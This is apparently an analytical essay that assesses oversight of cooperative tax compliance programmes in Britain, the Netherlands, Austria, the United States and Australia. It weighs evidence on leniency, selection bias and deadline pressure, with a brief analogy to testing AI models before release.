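UK Uncut could sue, much as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to be able to, though it had none of the access to negotiations that they proposed. Savin, a tax lawyer, observed that the case had proved that a campaign group can challenge a supposedly confidential settlement. The case also made HMRC's internal emails public. Another lawyer, Jason Collins, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *HMRC tax settlements were "reasonable", NAO says, as campaigners granted court challenge*, warned that businesses would now find it harder to talk frankly to HMRC. He advises companies, so he has an interest in confidentiality, but his worry is fair for a programme that depends on disclosure.

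### Defensible settlements that nobody could verify

By 2013 HMRC could say that an auditor, a retired judge and the High Court had all examined its conduct and that none had found an unreasonable settlement. Few people outside HMRC had been able to check this. The committee could not see the files, and even some HMRC specialists did not know why their superiors had settled, because HMRC had excluded them from the final negotiations and then not explained the result. The National Audit Office found that whistleblowers had often raised concerns based on a partial understanding of a settlement, but that the concerns "made sense" given what they knew.

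The published review only partly solves this problem. Park's full reports remain confidential, and the summary does not give company D's full potential liability or the odds of defeating its defences. Readers therefore cannot check the sum themselves and have to decide whether to trust Park.

HMRC brought much of the suspicion on itself. Taxpayer confidentiality prevented it from publishing the files, but it could still have kept notes of its meetings, taken legal advice in writing and sent the settlements to its own board. These steps would probably have added a few weeks to disputes that had already lasted a decade. HMRC skipped them partly because it lacked expertise at the top. When it settled with company A, the Permanent Secretary for Tax was the only commissioner with detailed knowledge of tax, so he was the natural person both to negotiate and to approve the deal. Park thought the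 Permanent Secretary should have negotiated it and left the approval to someone else.

### What HMRC changed

HMRC created the post of tax assurance commissioner in 2012. The commissioner and two others must approve the largest settlements, usually those with more than £100 million at stake, but the commissioner otherwise takes no part in individual companies' tax affairs. This arrangement would have stopped Hartnett from approving his own deals. The committee had asked for a demonstrably independent assessor with a role fixed in law, but HMRC gave the job to one of its own senior officials.

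Two boards now sit below the commissioners. Their members are independent of the officials working on each case. One board usually considers disputes worth more than £15 million and can decide them, return them for more work or refer them upwards. The other usually considers those worth more than £100 million and makes recommendations to the commissioners. The boards receive legal advice and an opinion on whether each proposed settlement follows the published strategy.

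HMRC revised that strategy in July 2011. The guidance now bars officials from conceding one issue in return for the company conceding another. The National Audit Office thought this unrealistic, because issues inevitably become linked when they are negotiated together. Collins objected to the ban on splitting the difference, claiming it could be costing HMRC hundreds of millions of pounds. Company D's settlement shows why he might be right about a single case.

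There is a good argument for strict rules, however. Accountants and companies told the auditors in 2011 that businesses used to have an incentive to create several avoidance schemes so they could give some up in negotiations. Treating each issue separately made this less attractive. A compromise may therefore raise more money at first but encourage more avoidance later. Bullock, another tax lawyer, proposed restoring HMRC's old flexibility under independent supervision, preferably by judges. Australia's tax agency already has former judges review all its large settlements.

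HMRC also began to test samples of closed cases and to report some of the results to Parliament. The National Audit Office kept its access to individual settlements. That access may be the most valuable safeguard, because it made the 2012 review possible and the auditors do not depend on HMRC's goodwill to use it. In 2012, though, HMRC intended its new internal arrangements to make further outside reviews of that kind unnecessary.

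### The programme in 2026

The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) reports that HMRC now deals with about 2,000 large business groups in this way, through 168 officials called customer compliance managers. In 2024-25, 33% of its new compliance cases began with a company's own disclosure. This suggests that companies do share problems, although HMRC's records are patchy and some disclosure is compulsory. Large businesses must report an uncertain tax position that could save them £5 million or more.

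The auditors had "little doubt" that the work was good value for money. HMRC estimates that its large business directorate collected or protected £15.8 billion in 2024-25, or £95 for every £1 it spent on staff pay. The auditors' broader calculation, which includes overheads and the work of other directorates, gives about £58. Both are averages, and HMRC could not say what an extra pound of spending would bring in.

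HMRC estimates that unpaid tax from large businesses fell from £7.5 billion in 2005-06 to £3.9 billion in 2020-21, then rose to £5.8 billion in 2023-24. As a share of all the tax due in Britain, it fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, then rose to 0.7%. The long decline is consistent with a successful programme, but other changes in tax law and enforcement may explain some of it. The recent rise is hard to interpret because the annual figures are volatile. The estimate is also a poor measure of leniency because about half of the unpaid tax comes from disagreements over what the law means, and an agency that accepted more of the companies' interpretations might report a smaller figure.

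HMRC's internal checks found that officials had followed the governance rules in 98.1% of the cases reviewed in 2024-25. But most of those cases were probably routine, since only 55 large-business cases went to a board that year, while the directorate closed 1,792. The failures of 2008 to 2010 occurred in a few very large settlements, when HMRC was following its rules in most other cases.

HMRC's published testing covers even less of this. It included 20 large-business cases. Four of them had needed a board's approval, and HMRC had followed the rules in all four. The auditors looked at governance in 21 cases themselves and found no breaches. They selected most of their wider sample of 25 cases, but invited HMRC to put forward eight.

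The 2026 audit checked whether the right people had approved the settlements. It did not examine how much tax individual companies paid or whether the amounts were correct, whereas Park had tested whether the settlements were good enough. HMRC also could not say how 153 appeals by large businesses ended without a ruling in 2024-25. Some may have been settled, and others withdrawn by either side. Settlements could therefore become steadily more generous without anyone noticing, even if officials followed every procedure.

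### The sanction that HMRC has never used

Since 2016, HMRC has been able to put a large business into "special measures" if it persistently engages in aggressive tax planning or refuses to deal openly with the agency. The company then faces further sanctions if its behaviour does not improve. HMRC has considered special measures for a small number of businesses but has never used them.

HMRC says that it designed the power as a deterrent, and that serious misconduct by large businesses is rare. On this view, the empty list is a sign of success. Some evidence supports this. HMRC estimates that evasion accounts for 2% of the unpaid tax of large businesses, compared with 14% for taxpayers as a whole, and in March 2025 it rated only 10 large businesses as high risk. It also uses milder sanctions increasingly often, issuing 636 penalties to large businesses in 2024-25, up from 164 in 2021-22.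 HMRC won wholly or largely in 46 of the 51 tribunal and court decisions in its disputes with large businesses in 2024-25.

The other explanation is that HMRC is reluctant to confront its largest taxpayers. One business has been in the High Risk Corporates Programme since it began in 2006, and five more have been there for at least five years. Long disputes can have innocent causes, but special measures would seem most relevant to these companies. HMRC suspended 71% of the £292 million in penalties it issued to large businesses between 2021-22 and 2024-25, on conditions meant to make companies cooperate and improve their systems. Several respondents to a government consultation thought that HMRC suspended penalties inconsistently. Even HMRC's high success rate in court is ambiguous, because it would win most of its cases if it litigated only the safest ones.

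The penalties and court cases show that HMRC does act against companies in the programme, which makes wholesale capture unlikely. They do not show that its strongest sanction, special measures, deters anyone. That would require evidence that the businesses HMRC considered for special measures changed their behaviour once they learned of the threat. The National Audit Office gives no such evidence, and it recommended that HMRC find out what stops it from using special measures.

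## Dutch horizontal monitoring and similar programmes in Austria and Sweden

HMRC treats a company's openness as one sign of how much risk it poses. Its programme includes all of its largest corporate taxpayers, so Britain has no comparable companies outside the programme. In the Netherlands, large organisations can choose whether to sign a cooperative agreement with the tax agency, and most have not. Researchers have therefore compared participants with non-participants, using surveys and, in one study, audit results.

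The Dutch agency calls its scheme horizontal monitoring, as opposed to "vertical" supervision through ordinary audits. It began in 2005 with a pilot of about twenty very large businesses. The agency then extended it to other very large businesses, to medium-sized ones, and finally to small firms, which take part through their accountants or tax advisers.

### How the Dutch scheme works

A company and the agency usually try to resolve their old disputes before the company joins. *Designing Co-operative Compliance Programmes* (Szudoczky and Majdanska, 2017) says this may involve settling tax debts. The agency also considers how open the company is and whether it is willing to control its tax risks. A company with a weak tax control framework can still join if it agrees to improve it within a certain time.

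The two sides then sign a covenant that commits them to trust, mutual understanding and transparency. *Cooperative compliance programmes* (Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues, 2021) describes standard terms that follow the usual exchange of full disclosure for quick answers.

Suppose a company plans to sell a patent to a foreign subsidiary and is unsure what price the tax rules require. It explains the sale to the tax agency before filing its return, and ideally before the sale. The agency gives its view, and if the company accepts it, a later auditor has little left to dispute. The agency can answer informally, which is quicker than issuing an official ruling but leaves less for an outsider to examine.

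The agency then audits less after the company files, relying on the tax control framework and on the checks its internal auditors and outside accountants already make. The agency calls this "justifiable trust".

### The Stevens committee

The Dutch parliament asked for an evaluation, and in November 2011 the government appointed a five-member committee chaired by Leo Stevens, a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam. For its report, *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012), the committee held round-table discussions, interviewed other Dutch regulators and surveyed more than 3,500 tax officials, over 60% of whom replied. The committee was blunt, although it was not fully independent, because one member, Lisette van der Hel, also worked for the tax agency.

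According to the Tax and Customs Administration's *Summary of the ‘Tax supervision’ report*, the agency launched the scheme with a short statement of principles but did not prepare a business case, measure the starting position or decide how to recognise success. Seven years later, it could not show that the scheme had reduced costs for companies or for itself, and it did not know how the scheme had affected compliance or tax revenue. The most serious failure was not measuring the starting position, because nobody could reconstruct it afterwards.

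The committee thought the agency had good reason to trust the very large businesses, because corporate governance rules already required them to have strong internal controls. It did not think the same of medium-sized businesses, since many had inadequate tax control frameworks and building better ones might cost more than the scheme was worth to them. It thought the agency had extended the scheme to these businesses too quickly.

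Officials also worried that budget cuts might absorb any time saved by horizontal monitoring, so that dishonest taxpayers outside the scheme would face less supervision than before. The committee asked the agency to show that it was using the time saved for stricter supervision, and to stop losing specialist knowledge.

The committee also found that the same official might act both as a partner under the covenant and as the authority that decides on the company's tax return, and that these roles were easy to confuse. It wanted officials to make clear which role they were performing. This is weaker than separating the roles, since the same person could still perform both.

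Despite all this, the committee endorsed the idea, particularly for very large businesses, and saw no need to put it into legislation. By then the agency was redesigning the scheme. It no longer presented horizontal monitoring as the future of supervision, and used it as one method among several, alongside audits and investigations. It also planned to group the largest medium-sized businesses with the very large ones, and to deal with the other medium-sized ones through their accountants and advisers. Goslinga and colleagues later wrote that about 8,500 organisations could sign their own covenant and that roughly one in six had done so. Most were far smaller than the companies in the British disputes, because an organisation could qualify as large with a turnover of just over €10 million.

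### Did companies with a covenant make fewer errors?

*The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence because it combines surveys with audits. Three of the four researchers, including van der Hel, worked for the tax agency.

The agency selected 274 of the country's roughly 7,000 largest for-profit businesses, deliberately including extra companies with covenants. Each company's senior tax or finance staff answered a survey about its controls and its dealings with the agency, and the officials who dealt with the company answered a similar one. The agency then set out to audit all of the companies between June 2014 and September 2016, whether or not they looked risky. Agencies normally audit the companies they suspect, so ordinary audit results are poor evidence about the rest. The researchers obtained complete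 information on 169 companies, 47 of which had a covenant.

The auditors corrected the value added tax (VAT) of 57% of the companies and the corporate income tax of 59%. Where they made corrections, these averaged about €70,000 in VAT and €1.8 million in taxable income. To compare companies of different sizes, the researchers divided each company's corrections by the threshold below which the auditors considered an error too small to matter. They sorted the results into five categories, from no correction to the largest, and also counted the corrections.

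Companies with a covenant did not have significantly fewer or smaller corrections. The correlation between having a covenant and the size of corrections was −0.12 for income tax and −0.03 for VAT, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. With 169 companies, the 95% confidence interval for the income tax figure runs from about −0.27 to +0.03, so covenants may have been associated with a modest reduction in errors or with none.

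The researchers also built a statistical model that accounted for each company's size, complexity, openness, controls and relationship with the agency. The covenant made no significant difference there either. Siglé and colleagues suggest that the covenant's benefits were already counted in the model as effects of openness and good relationships, which were more common among participants. That is plausible, but it cannot explain why the unadjusted correlations were also weak.

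The model did show a benefit from good relationships. A company that rated its relationship with the agency one standard deviation higher scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on the scale of income tax corrections. The model showed no such link for VAT, perhaps because junior staff and software handle VAT, while senior managers, who know the officials, handle income tax. In a summary for Austaxpolicy, the researchers wrote that their results could support the worldwide move towards cooperation.

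This result is fragile, however. The simple correlation between a good relationship and the size of income tax corrections was only −0.05. The larger figure appears only after the model adjusts for other factors, including how fairly companies thought the agency treated them. Companies that felt fairly treated had larger income tax corrections, with a coefficient of 0.29, and the researchers could not explain why. Feeling fairly treated and having a good relationship had a correlation of 0.61. When two attitudes are this similar, a model that includes both can produce large effects in opposite directions that mean very little.

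Companies with better tax control frameworks had fewer corrections, with coefficients of −0.22 for VAT and −0.16 for income tax, but the total amount corrected was not significantly smaller. Siglé and colleagues think the frameworks prevent honest mistakes, which are numerous, but do little about deliberate tax planning, which accounts for more of the money. They also mention the possibility that good controls help companies hide deliberate errors from auditors.

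### Who joins, and what happens afterwards

Goslinga and three colleagues, all of whom worked for the tax agency, used surveys from 2014, 2016 and 2018 to compare 102 participating organisations with 292 others. Participants tended to be larger (36% had a turnover of €50 million or more, compared with 25% of the others), but they were no more likely to be multinational or listed on a stock exchange.

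The biggest difference was in openness. Both the organisations and the officials who dealt with them gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Participants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, rated by the organisation | 5.61 | 3.68 |
| Openness, rated by the official | 4.79 | 3.20 |
| Tax control framework, rated by the organisation | 4.84 | 4.20 |
| Tax control framework, rated by the official | 4.84 | 3.88 |
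| Working relationship, rated by the organisation | 5.93 | 5.02 |
| Working relationship, rated by the official | 5.91 | 4.90 |

Officials rated both participants and non-participants as less open than the organisations rated themselves, but they agreed that participants were much more open. Participants also wanted certainty about their tax position more than non-participants did, and felt they had more of it. They did not report significantly lower compliance costs, and they attached no more importance to complying with the law. Organisations therefore seem to join mainly for certainty.

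Participants that had been in the scheme longer had weaker tax control frameworks. For each additional standard deviation of time in the scheme, organisations rated their own frameworks 0.23 standard deviations lower and officials rated them 0.22 lower. Officials also reported poorer relationships with long-standing participants.

Goslinga and colleagues suggest that organisations work hard on their controls to join and then lose interest, while the agency turns its attention elsewhere. But they surveyed each organisation only once, so they did not observe any framework getting worse. The organisations that joined early may instead have had weaker controls from the start. The Stevens committee's complaint about rapid expansion makes this quite plausible. Regular retesting would be sensible under either explanation, because an agency that relies on a company's controls needs to know their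 current condition.

### Selection bias

The agency admits organisations partly because they are open and have good controls, or are willing to build them. Participants therefore naturally score better than non-participants on openness and controls. This selection bias makes a difference in who joined look like an effect of the programme.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose half of 1,000 companies are careful and half are careless, and auditors would find errors in 20% of the careful companies and 60% of the careless ones. The programme has no effect, but it appeals more to careful companies, so 400 of them join and only 100 careless ones do.

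- Among the 500 participants, auditors find errors in 80 careful companies and 60 careless ones, which is 140 companies, or 28%.
- Among the 500 non-participants, they find errors in 20 careful companies and 240 careless ones, which is 260 companies, or 52%.

Participants have an error rate 24 percentage points lower, although the programme has not prevented a single error. In general,

observed difference = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway.

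In this example, the whole difference in error rates would have existed without the programme. A researcher who could tell careful companies from careless ones would find a 20% error rate among careful companies both inside and outside the programme. In practice, researchers can measure carefulness only roughly from surveys and company records.

An agency could avoid the problem if it admitted some applicants by lottery and compared them with those it turned away. It could also audit companies before they join and again a few years later, and audit a group that stays out at the same times. The Dutch agency did neither when it introduced the scheme.

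Selection bias makes the audit results slightly more discouraging. If the scheme attracts careful companies, participants should have had fewer errors than other companies even if it achieved nothing, but the difference was too small to detect.

### The Austrian pilot

Austria copied the Dutch idea in a pilot that began in 2011. Fifteen corporate groups took part, and 13 stayed to the end. Each needed a record of complying with tax law, and had to have a tax control framework or be willing to build one. The tax administration excluded banks and the most complex industrial groups. After a final ordinary audit, each company signed a declaration of intent and met officials two to four times a year to discuss current tax questions. The officials' answers were not legally binding, but both sides generally kept to them. Austria put the programme into law in 2019.

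Eberhartinger and Zieser (2021), in *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms' Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management*, surveyed tax managers at nine of the 13 participants and at 31 other large companies. They had no measurements from before the pilot, so they asked the managers about both the current situation and how much it had changed. The managers rated changes from −3 (strong decrease) to +3 (strong increase).

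Participants reported a large increase in certainty about their tax position, averaging +2.2, while the other companies reported a slight decrease of −0.4. Participants also thought their tax risk had fallen slightly (−0.8), whereas the others thought theirs had risen (+1.2). Compliance costs rose less for participants, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the different periods the managers were describing.

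Participants also rated their tax risk management higher than non-participants did, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.3. But both groups reported almost the same improvement, +1.2 and +1.1. Eberhartinger and Zieser conclude that participants probably had better systems before they joined, which is consistent with selection bias. The two groups also reported similar improvements in their compliance with tax law, although participants' relations with the tax administration had improved much more.

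Nine companies is a very small sample, and managers who chose to join a programme may exaggerate its benefits. The increase in certainty is still believable because it is large and the programme provides early answers. The survey is not evidence that participants became more law-abiding than other companies.

### Equal treatment and state aid

Many people object to these programmes on principle because large companies get quick answers and a named contact, while small businesses have to wait for an audit. Unequal treatment was one of the objections in Sweden, where the tax agency introduced a similar programme for large companies and later withdrew it. Swedish companies also had doubts. Goslinga and colleagues, citing Lotta Björklund Larsen's 2016 study of the Swedish project, say that openness puts moral pressure on companies whose tax arrangements are legal but close to the limit. If so,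 the companies whose tax planning most concerns an agency are probably the least likely to join.

In the European Union, the objection has a legal form because EU law generally forbids state aid, including tax measures that favour some companies over others. A measure counts as state aid if it gives certain companies an advantage, the state pays for that advantage, and the measure distorts competition and affects trade between member states.

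Szudoczky and Majdanska applied these conditions to the Dutch, Irish, Italian and Austrian programmes. They accept that participants probably receive an advantage through lower compliance costs and a better reputation. But an advantage is state aid only if it costs the state money. In a German shipping case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law allowing shipowners to pay foreign crews less was not state aid, although it incidentally reduced social security contributions. By the same reasoning, a tax agency can offer quicker answers and lighter audits as long as it still collects all the tax due.

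The Italian programme is harder to defend because the state gives up money by reducing penalties by up to half for companies that disclose a tax risk before they file. The programme may increase tax revenue overall, but that is not a defence, because the legal test is based on what each company receives.

Supporters of these programmes also argue that large companies differ from small ones because their affairs are more complex, they have more opportunities for aggressive tax planning and they pay a large share of corporate tax. Szudoczky and Majdanska find this reasonable but point out that any turnover threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ireland set its threshold at €162 million and Italy at €10 billion. Italy also admitted companies that invested at least €30 million in the country, which has nothing to do with how reliably they pay tax. Szudoczky and Majdanska prefer criteria connected to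 tax collection, such as a company's compliance record and the quality of its controls.

Officials' discretion creates a further risk. If an agency picks favourites from among the companies that meet its published conditions, the programme may be unlawful for that reason alone, although a short pilot might be excused. Agencies can address this by publishing clear conditions and applying them to everyone. The Dutch scheme does fairly well on this point because it is open to all large organisations and has a version for small firms.

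None of these replies would protect an agency that quietly applied the law more generously to participants, because it would be granting state aid however well it had designed the programme. Szudoczky and Majdanska warn that such "sweetheart deals" would be very hard to detect, because an informal assurance can have the same effect as a formal ruling.

### Why these studies cannot detect leniency

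The size of an audit correction depends on both the error in the tax return and the auditor's willingness to correct it. Suppose two companies each underpay by €10 million. The auditors correct the full amount at one company but only €4 million at the other, which has a covenant. A researcher who sees only the corrections would conclude that the company with the covenant was more compliant.

The Dutch agency's own staff carried out the audits and reviewed their quality. Better tax returns and more lenient auditors would each have reduced the corrections at companies with covenants. The lack of a clear reduction is therefore weak evidence that neither effect was large, unless these companies filed worse returns and lenient auditors left the errors uncorrected.

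Audits are even less likely to reveal leniency that occurs before a company files, because a return based on a generous early answer will match what the agency agreed to. The surveys would not reveal it either, because companies would report more certainty and a better relationship whether the answers they received were generous or correct.

Participants' long-term effective tax rates, the share of profit paid in tax, ranged from 14% to 33% and showed no trend during the Austrian pilot. This is weak evidence against a growing pattern of large concessions, and an effective tax rate is too crude to reveal a generous answer on a single transaction.

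There is fairly good evidence that cooperation improves openness and certainty, but only weak evidence that it improves compliance. To find out whether cooperation also produces leniency, someone outside the agency would have to judge whether the law supported a random sample of the positions officials had accepted from companies inside and outside the programme. Sir Andrew Park did something similar for five British settlements, but none of these studies did so for the Dutch or Austrian programmes.

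## The US programme that audits companies before they file

The Dutch and Austrian agencies answer a company's questions early and then audit it less. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) instead does most of the audit before the company files its tax return, through a programme called the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP). CAP is the tax arrangement closest to pre-deployment testing, because officials review a completed transaction before the company reports it.

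The IRS started CAP in March 2005 with 17 volunteer companies. At the time, IRS audits of the largest companies finished about 50 months after filing, and appeals usually added two or three years. In the meantime, each company had to hold reserves for tax it might owe.

### One tax year in the programme

The IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP)* (2025), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, contains the current rules. A company whose tax year is the calendar year 2027 applies in September or October 2026 and gets an answer the following February. The IRS considers how cooperative the company has been, how complex its affairs are and whether both sides have enough staff. If the IRS accepts the company, they sign a memorandum of understanding for that year only, and the company has to reapply for the next.

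An official called the account coordinator becomes the company's main contact. The two sides agree on a list of issues and on a materiality threshold, the amount above which the company must disclose an issue. The IRS has the final say over which issues it reviews.

The company must then disclose each material transaction within 30 days of completing it, with the facts, the tax treatment it proposes and the law behind that treatment. If it needs longer, it can send what it has within 30 days and the rest within 90. The final deadline for disclosures is 90 days after the tax year ends. Unlike the Dutch scheme, CAP does not normally cover transactions that a company is still planning.

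Once both sides agree that the company has fully disclosed an issue, the IRS normally has 90 days to resolve it. Officials may accept or reject the company's treatment, and they record their view in an issue resolution agreement. If the company disagrees, the issue can go to a fast settlement procedure, and the company keeps its right to appeal.

Within 30 days of filing, an officer declares under penalty of perjury that the company has disclosed and resolved every material issue, or lists the exceptions. The IRS then sends a full acceptance letter, or a partial one that leaves the remaining issues open. Officials compare the return with the agreements and close the examination only if they match. Federal law generally allows the IRS to inspect a company's books only once for each tax year, and the review before filing does not count towards that limit.

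Companies with few issues and a good record can move to lighter phases. In Compliance Maintenance, the IRS reviews less, but the company must disclose as much as before. In the lightest phase, Bridge Plus, officials assess a package of documents and then check a draft return.

### Companies that withhold information

The IRS can't issue a summons, a legal demand for information, until the company has filed its tax return. If a participant hides a transaction or keeps giving incomplete answers, officials raise the problem informally and then send a written notice. If the company hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days, the IRS removes it from the programme and may audit it in the ordinary way. The main penalty is therefore a return to the ordinary audit system, which is a weaker deterrent when the IRS has fewer auditors.

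The IRS has been slow to use even this penalty. *The US Compliance Assurance Process* (de Widt, Mulligan and Oats, 2019) cites a 2013 finding that the agency had identified companies that were not transparent but had not asked any of them to leave. Some may have left voluntarily, and the IRS can also reject a company's next application, so the lack of expulsions does not prove that it tolerated concealment.

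Officials have another way to detect concealment. Large companies must list their uncertain tax positions with their returns, and the IRS tells its CAP teams to compare each list with what the company disclosed during the year.

### The inspector general's evaluation

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, compared CAP with ordinary audits of companies with more than $250 million in assets. Its 2013 report, *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback*, covers audits the IRS closed in fiscal years 2007 to 2011.

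| | CAP | Ordinary audits |
|---|---|---|
| Returns closed | 273 | 17,214 |
| Average length, including work before filing | 24 months | 39 months |
| Average staff hours per return | 2,911 | 855 |
| Average extra tax proposed per return | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Extra tax proposed per staff hour | $2,939 | $8,448 |

Companies got certainty much sooner, on average eight and a half months after filing. But each CAP return took as much staff time as about three and a half ordinary audits. TIGTA worried that auditing volunteers left the IRS less time to audit large companies that broke the rules and stayed out of the programme.

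The IRS objected that the comparison was not meaningful, because the companies differed in size and the audits differed in type. The objection is reasonable, since about 88% of CAP companies belonged to the category that teams of examiners audit every year, whereas most of the division's ordinary audits were of simpler companies. TIGTA replied that the pattern was similar after accounting for size and type, but published no figures for those comparisons.

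A more serious problem is that the revenue figures count only the extra tax that officials proposed after filing. If an official persuades a company to drop a $20 million deduction before filing, the company files a correct return and the IRS records no extra tax. About 77% of the staff time on CAP went into this pre-filing work, and neither TIGTA nor the IRS knew what it had achieved.

At the hourly rate of ordinary audits, 2,911 hours on a return would have produced about $24.6 million. CAP produced $8.6 million, so the work before filing would have had to add about $16 million in tax per return to make up the difference. That is possible for very large companies, but nobody measured how much tax this work added.

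TIGTA also questioned why CAP was free. The IRS charged companies $50,000 for an early agreement on a single issue, while participants in CAP could settle a whole year's issues for free. The IRS answered that auditing returns is its job, but agreed to consider a fee.

### What Congress's auditors could not measure

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported six months later. By then 161 of about 60,000 large corporate taxpayers were taking part. GAO's *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013) lists seven goals for the programme, including better compliance, faster audits and savings that would pay for more audits elsewhere. The IRS had set no target for any of them and, after eight years, had no measure of compliance.

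The IRS had better baseline data than the Dutch agency because it knew how long ordinary audits took and how much tax they produced, but it lacked a usable baseline for compliance. GAO wanted to compare companies' returns from before and after they joined, but the data were too inconsistent. The IRS had tried comparing the taxes paid by participants with those paid by similar companies, but the results were inconclusive.

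Even the basic figures were unreliable. According to a report for IRS managers, CAP audits took about 20 months, mostly after filing, but TIGTA's figure was 24 months, mostly before filing. TIGTA's total for staff time may also be too high, because staff recorded some of their hours under a code that included work outside CAP.

In a 2012 survey, 90% of the participants who replied said CAP had made them more certain of their tax position, and 80% were satisfied with how it resolved issues. As with the Dutch and Austrian surveys, we cannot tell from these results whether the IRS gave companies correct answers or generous ones.

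The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendations and produced an evaluation plan in June 2014. It reduced the seven goals to three and gave each one measures and targets. GAO later recorded that the measures for the compliance goal included the number of cases and returns closed. This number is a poor measure of compliance because it would rise if officials accepted whatever companies proposed. The IRS eventually found in its own analysis that CAP had not produced the savings it had hoped for, and it dropped the goal of using those savings for other audits.

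### Closure and redesign

In August 2016 the IRS stopped accepting new companies into CAP, which then had 181 participants. It cited limited resources and budget constraints in a statement that Tax Notes published as *Real-Time Audit Program Closed to New Participants* (2016). An interviewee told de Widt and colleagues that the programme had turned out to be "extremely personnel intensive" and also a burden on companies.

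Two years later, the IRS (2018) announced a redesign. The number of participants had fallen to 169, and the staff of the large-business division had shrunk by more than 25% since the programme began. Companies now had to list their main issues when they applied, so that the IRS could plan its work. The agency also introduced the 90-day goal for resolving issues and the declaration after filing, and could send difficult transfer pricing questions to a separate programme. The IRS (2019) then invited new companies to apply for 2020.

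The programme still accepts applications from US corporations with at least $10 million in assets. Since 2025, these have included privately held corporations that provide audited accounts. An applicant must not be under any investigation or in any litigation that would limit the IRS's access to its tax records, and must complete a questionnaire about its tax control framework. A company already in the programme can normally have only one earlier return still under examination. The IRS (2026) took applications for 2027 until 30 October, but its announcement does not include the current number of participants.

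### Does early certainty limit the audit?

Bogenschneider argues in *Non-Cooperative Compliance in the Corporate Tax Audit* that programmes such as CAP work like a tax incentive for large companies, because they limit how the agency will audit them. His main example is Walmart, which joined in 2005. A former executive alleged that the company had avoided up to $2.6 billion in US tax through a Chinese entity. Walmart rejected the allegation, saying that the matter had been independently investigated, that it had discussed the structure openly with the IRS through CAP, and that the IRS had closed the tax year in question.

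Bogenschneider infers that the roughly 180 other participants probably avoided large sums too, but one disputed allegation is weak evidence for that. He also blames a lack of comprehensive audits, which is hard to reconcile with the staff time that TIGTA found. His criticism applies better to the lighter phases. Account coordinators told GAO they were unsure how to monitor companies in Compliance Maintenance, and that some companies might "game" it. That phase had grown from 10 to 44 companies in less than a year.

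Walmart's answer also shows how a company can cite its participation in the programme as evidence that its tax arrangements are sound, while tax secrecy prevents outsiders from learning what the IRS examined.

Supporters of CAP reply that it reveals transactions an ordinary audit would miss. Officials and company tax executives both told GAO this, and some said companies disclosed more than they needed to because they feared removal from the programme. One tax expert thought companies valued certainty enough to concede some issues for it. These accounts are plausible, but they come from a few dozen people, many of whom worked in the programme or took part in it.

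Beck and Lisowsky, whose 2012 working paper de Widt and colleagues summarise, found from company accounts that participants had reported larger uncertain tax benefits than other companies before they joined CAP, and that these amounts fell afterwards. This is some evidence that CAP attracted companies with real uncertainties to resolve. The later fall is ambiguous, because an uncertain position disappears from the accounts both when the IRS accepts it and when the IRS rejects it and the company pays.

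CAP can't reveal much about companies that stay out. A tax executive at one such company told de Widt and colleagues that he would have to explain every position to an agent, and concluded, "forget it, I'll do it on audit". As in Sweden, the most aggressive companies may be the least likely to join.

### Deadlines set by the company's calendar

The company partly controls how much time the IRS has for a review before filing, because it chooses its accounting year and, within the period the law allows, when to file. Suppose a company with a calendar tax year discloses a transaction on the last permitted day, 31 March. The IRS's 90 days run until 29 June. If the company takes the usual extension and files in mid-October, the 90 days end well before it files. If it files on the ordinary due date in mid-April, the IRS has about two weeks to review the transaction before then.

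Officials and companies told GAO that some questions, including those about research tax credits and advance agreements on transfer pricing, take longer than even the extended period allows. An official who has to answer such a question in the last few weeks may be tempted to accept the company's view.

In 2003 the same IRS division set deadlines in a drive to close old audits, and TIGTA later reported concerns that examiners had closed some too early and overlooked significant issues. The IRS had chosen those deadlines itself, so the pressure to finish may matter more than who sets the date.

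CAP's partial acceptance letter is a good safeguard against this pressure. If officials run out of time on an issue, it stays open, and they can use their full powers to pursue it after the company files. A company that delays therefore risks losing the certainty it joined to get. Managers can also extend the 90 days. This approach works because the IRS can still correct a tax return after the company files it. Harm from a released AI model may be impossible to undo, so a fixed limit such as the 30-day window for covered frontier models is more worrying.

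According to early figures, officials spent an average of 2,237 hours on each return before it was filed, more than twice as long as on an entire ordinary audit. Even if the records overstate this, the review was not superficial. But an official can work hard on a case and still give way to the company at the end. IRS quality reviewers gave CAP audits high scores, rising to 98% for the 2009 tax year, but these scores mainly reflect whether staff followed procedures. By then the reviewers were checking only 18 of 101 cases.

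The pressure has probably increased since. Staff hours per CAP return fell from 4,348 in 2007 to 2,450 in 2011, though this may be because officials had become more experienced. The IRS had also lost a quarter of its large-business staff by the time it introduced the 90-day goal. An outside reviewer could test whether deadlines lead to concessions by comparing the issues that officials settled just before filing with similar ones they settled earlier in the year. In 2013 this would have meant searching each company's case file. The IRS has since required its teams to record issue resolution agreements in a central system, so the comparison should now be feasible.

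## Australia's review of tax settlements by retired judges, and the PwC leak

Since 2015 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has had retired judges read the files of some of its largest settlements. It also reduces its checks on the largest companies only after they provide evidence that they have paid the right amount of tax. Neither safeguard applied to the worst known abuse of cooperation in Australian tax, in which a partner at the accounting firm PwC leaked the government's confidential plans for a new tax law.

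### Trust that depends on evidence

The ATO used to offer large companies annual compliance arrangements, a form of cooperative compliance. In 2016 it introduced "justified trust", under which a company needs more than a reputation for openness to be trusted. The ATO chooses companies by size, monitoring about 100 of the largest continually and reviewing about 1,000 others regularly. A company with aggressive tax practices therefore can't stay out of the program by declining to sign up, as it can in the Netherlands or the United States.

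Under the ATO's *Obtaining high assurance*, a company can get the top rating only if the ATO has assurance over more than 90% of the company's tax and is satisfied that the company has reported its economic activity correctly. The second condition matters because a company could prove every dollar of the tax it declared and still have moved profits abroad.

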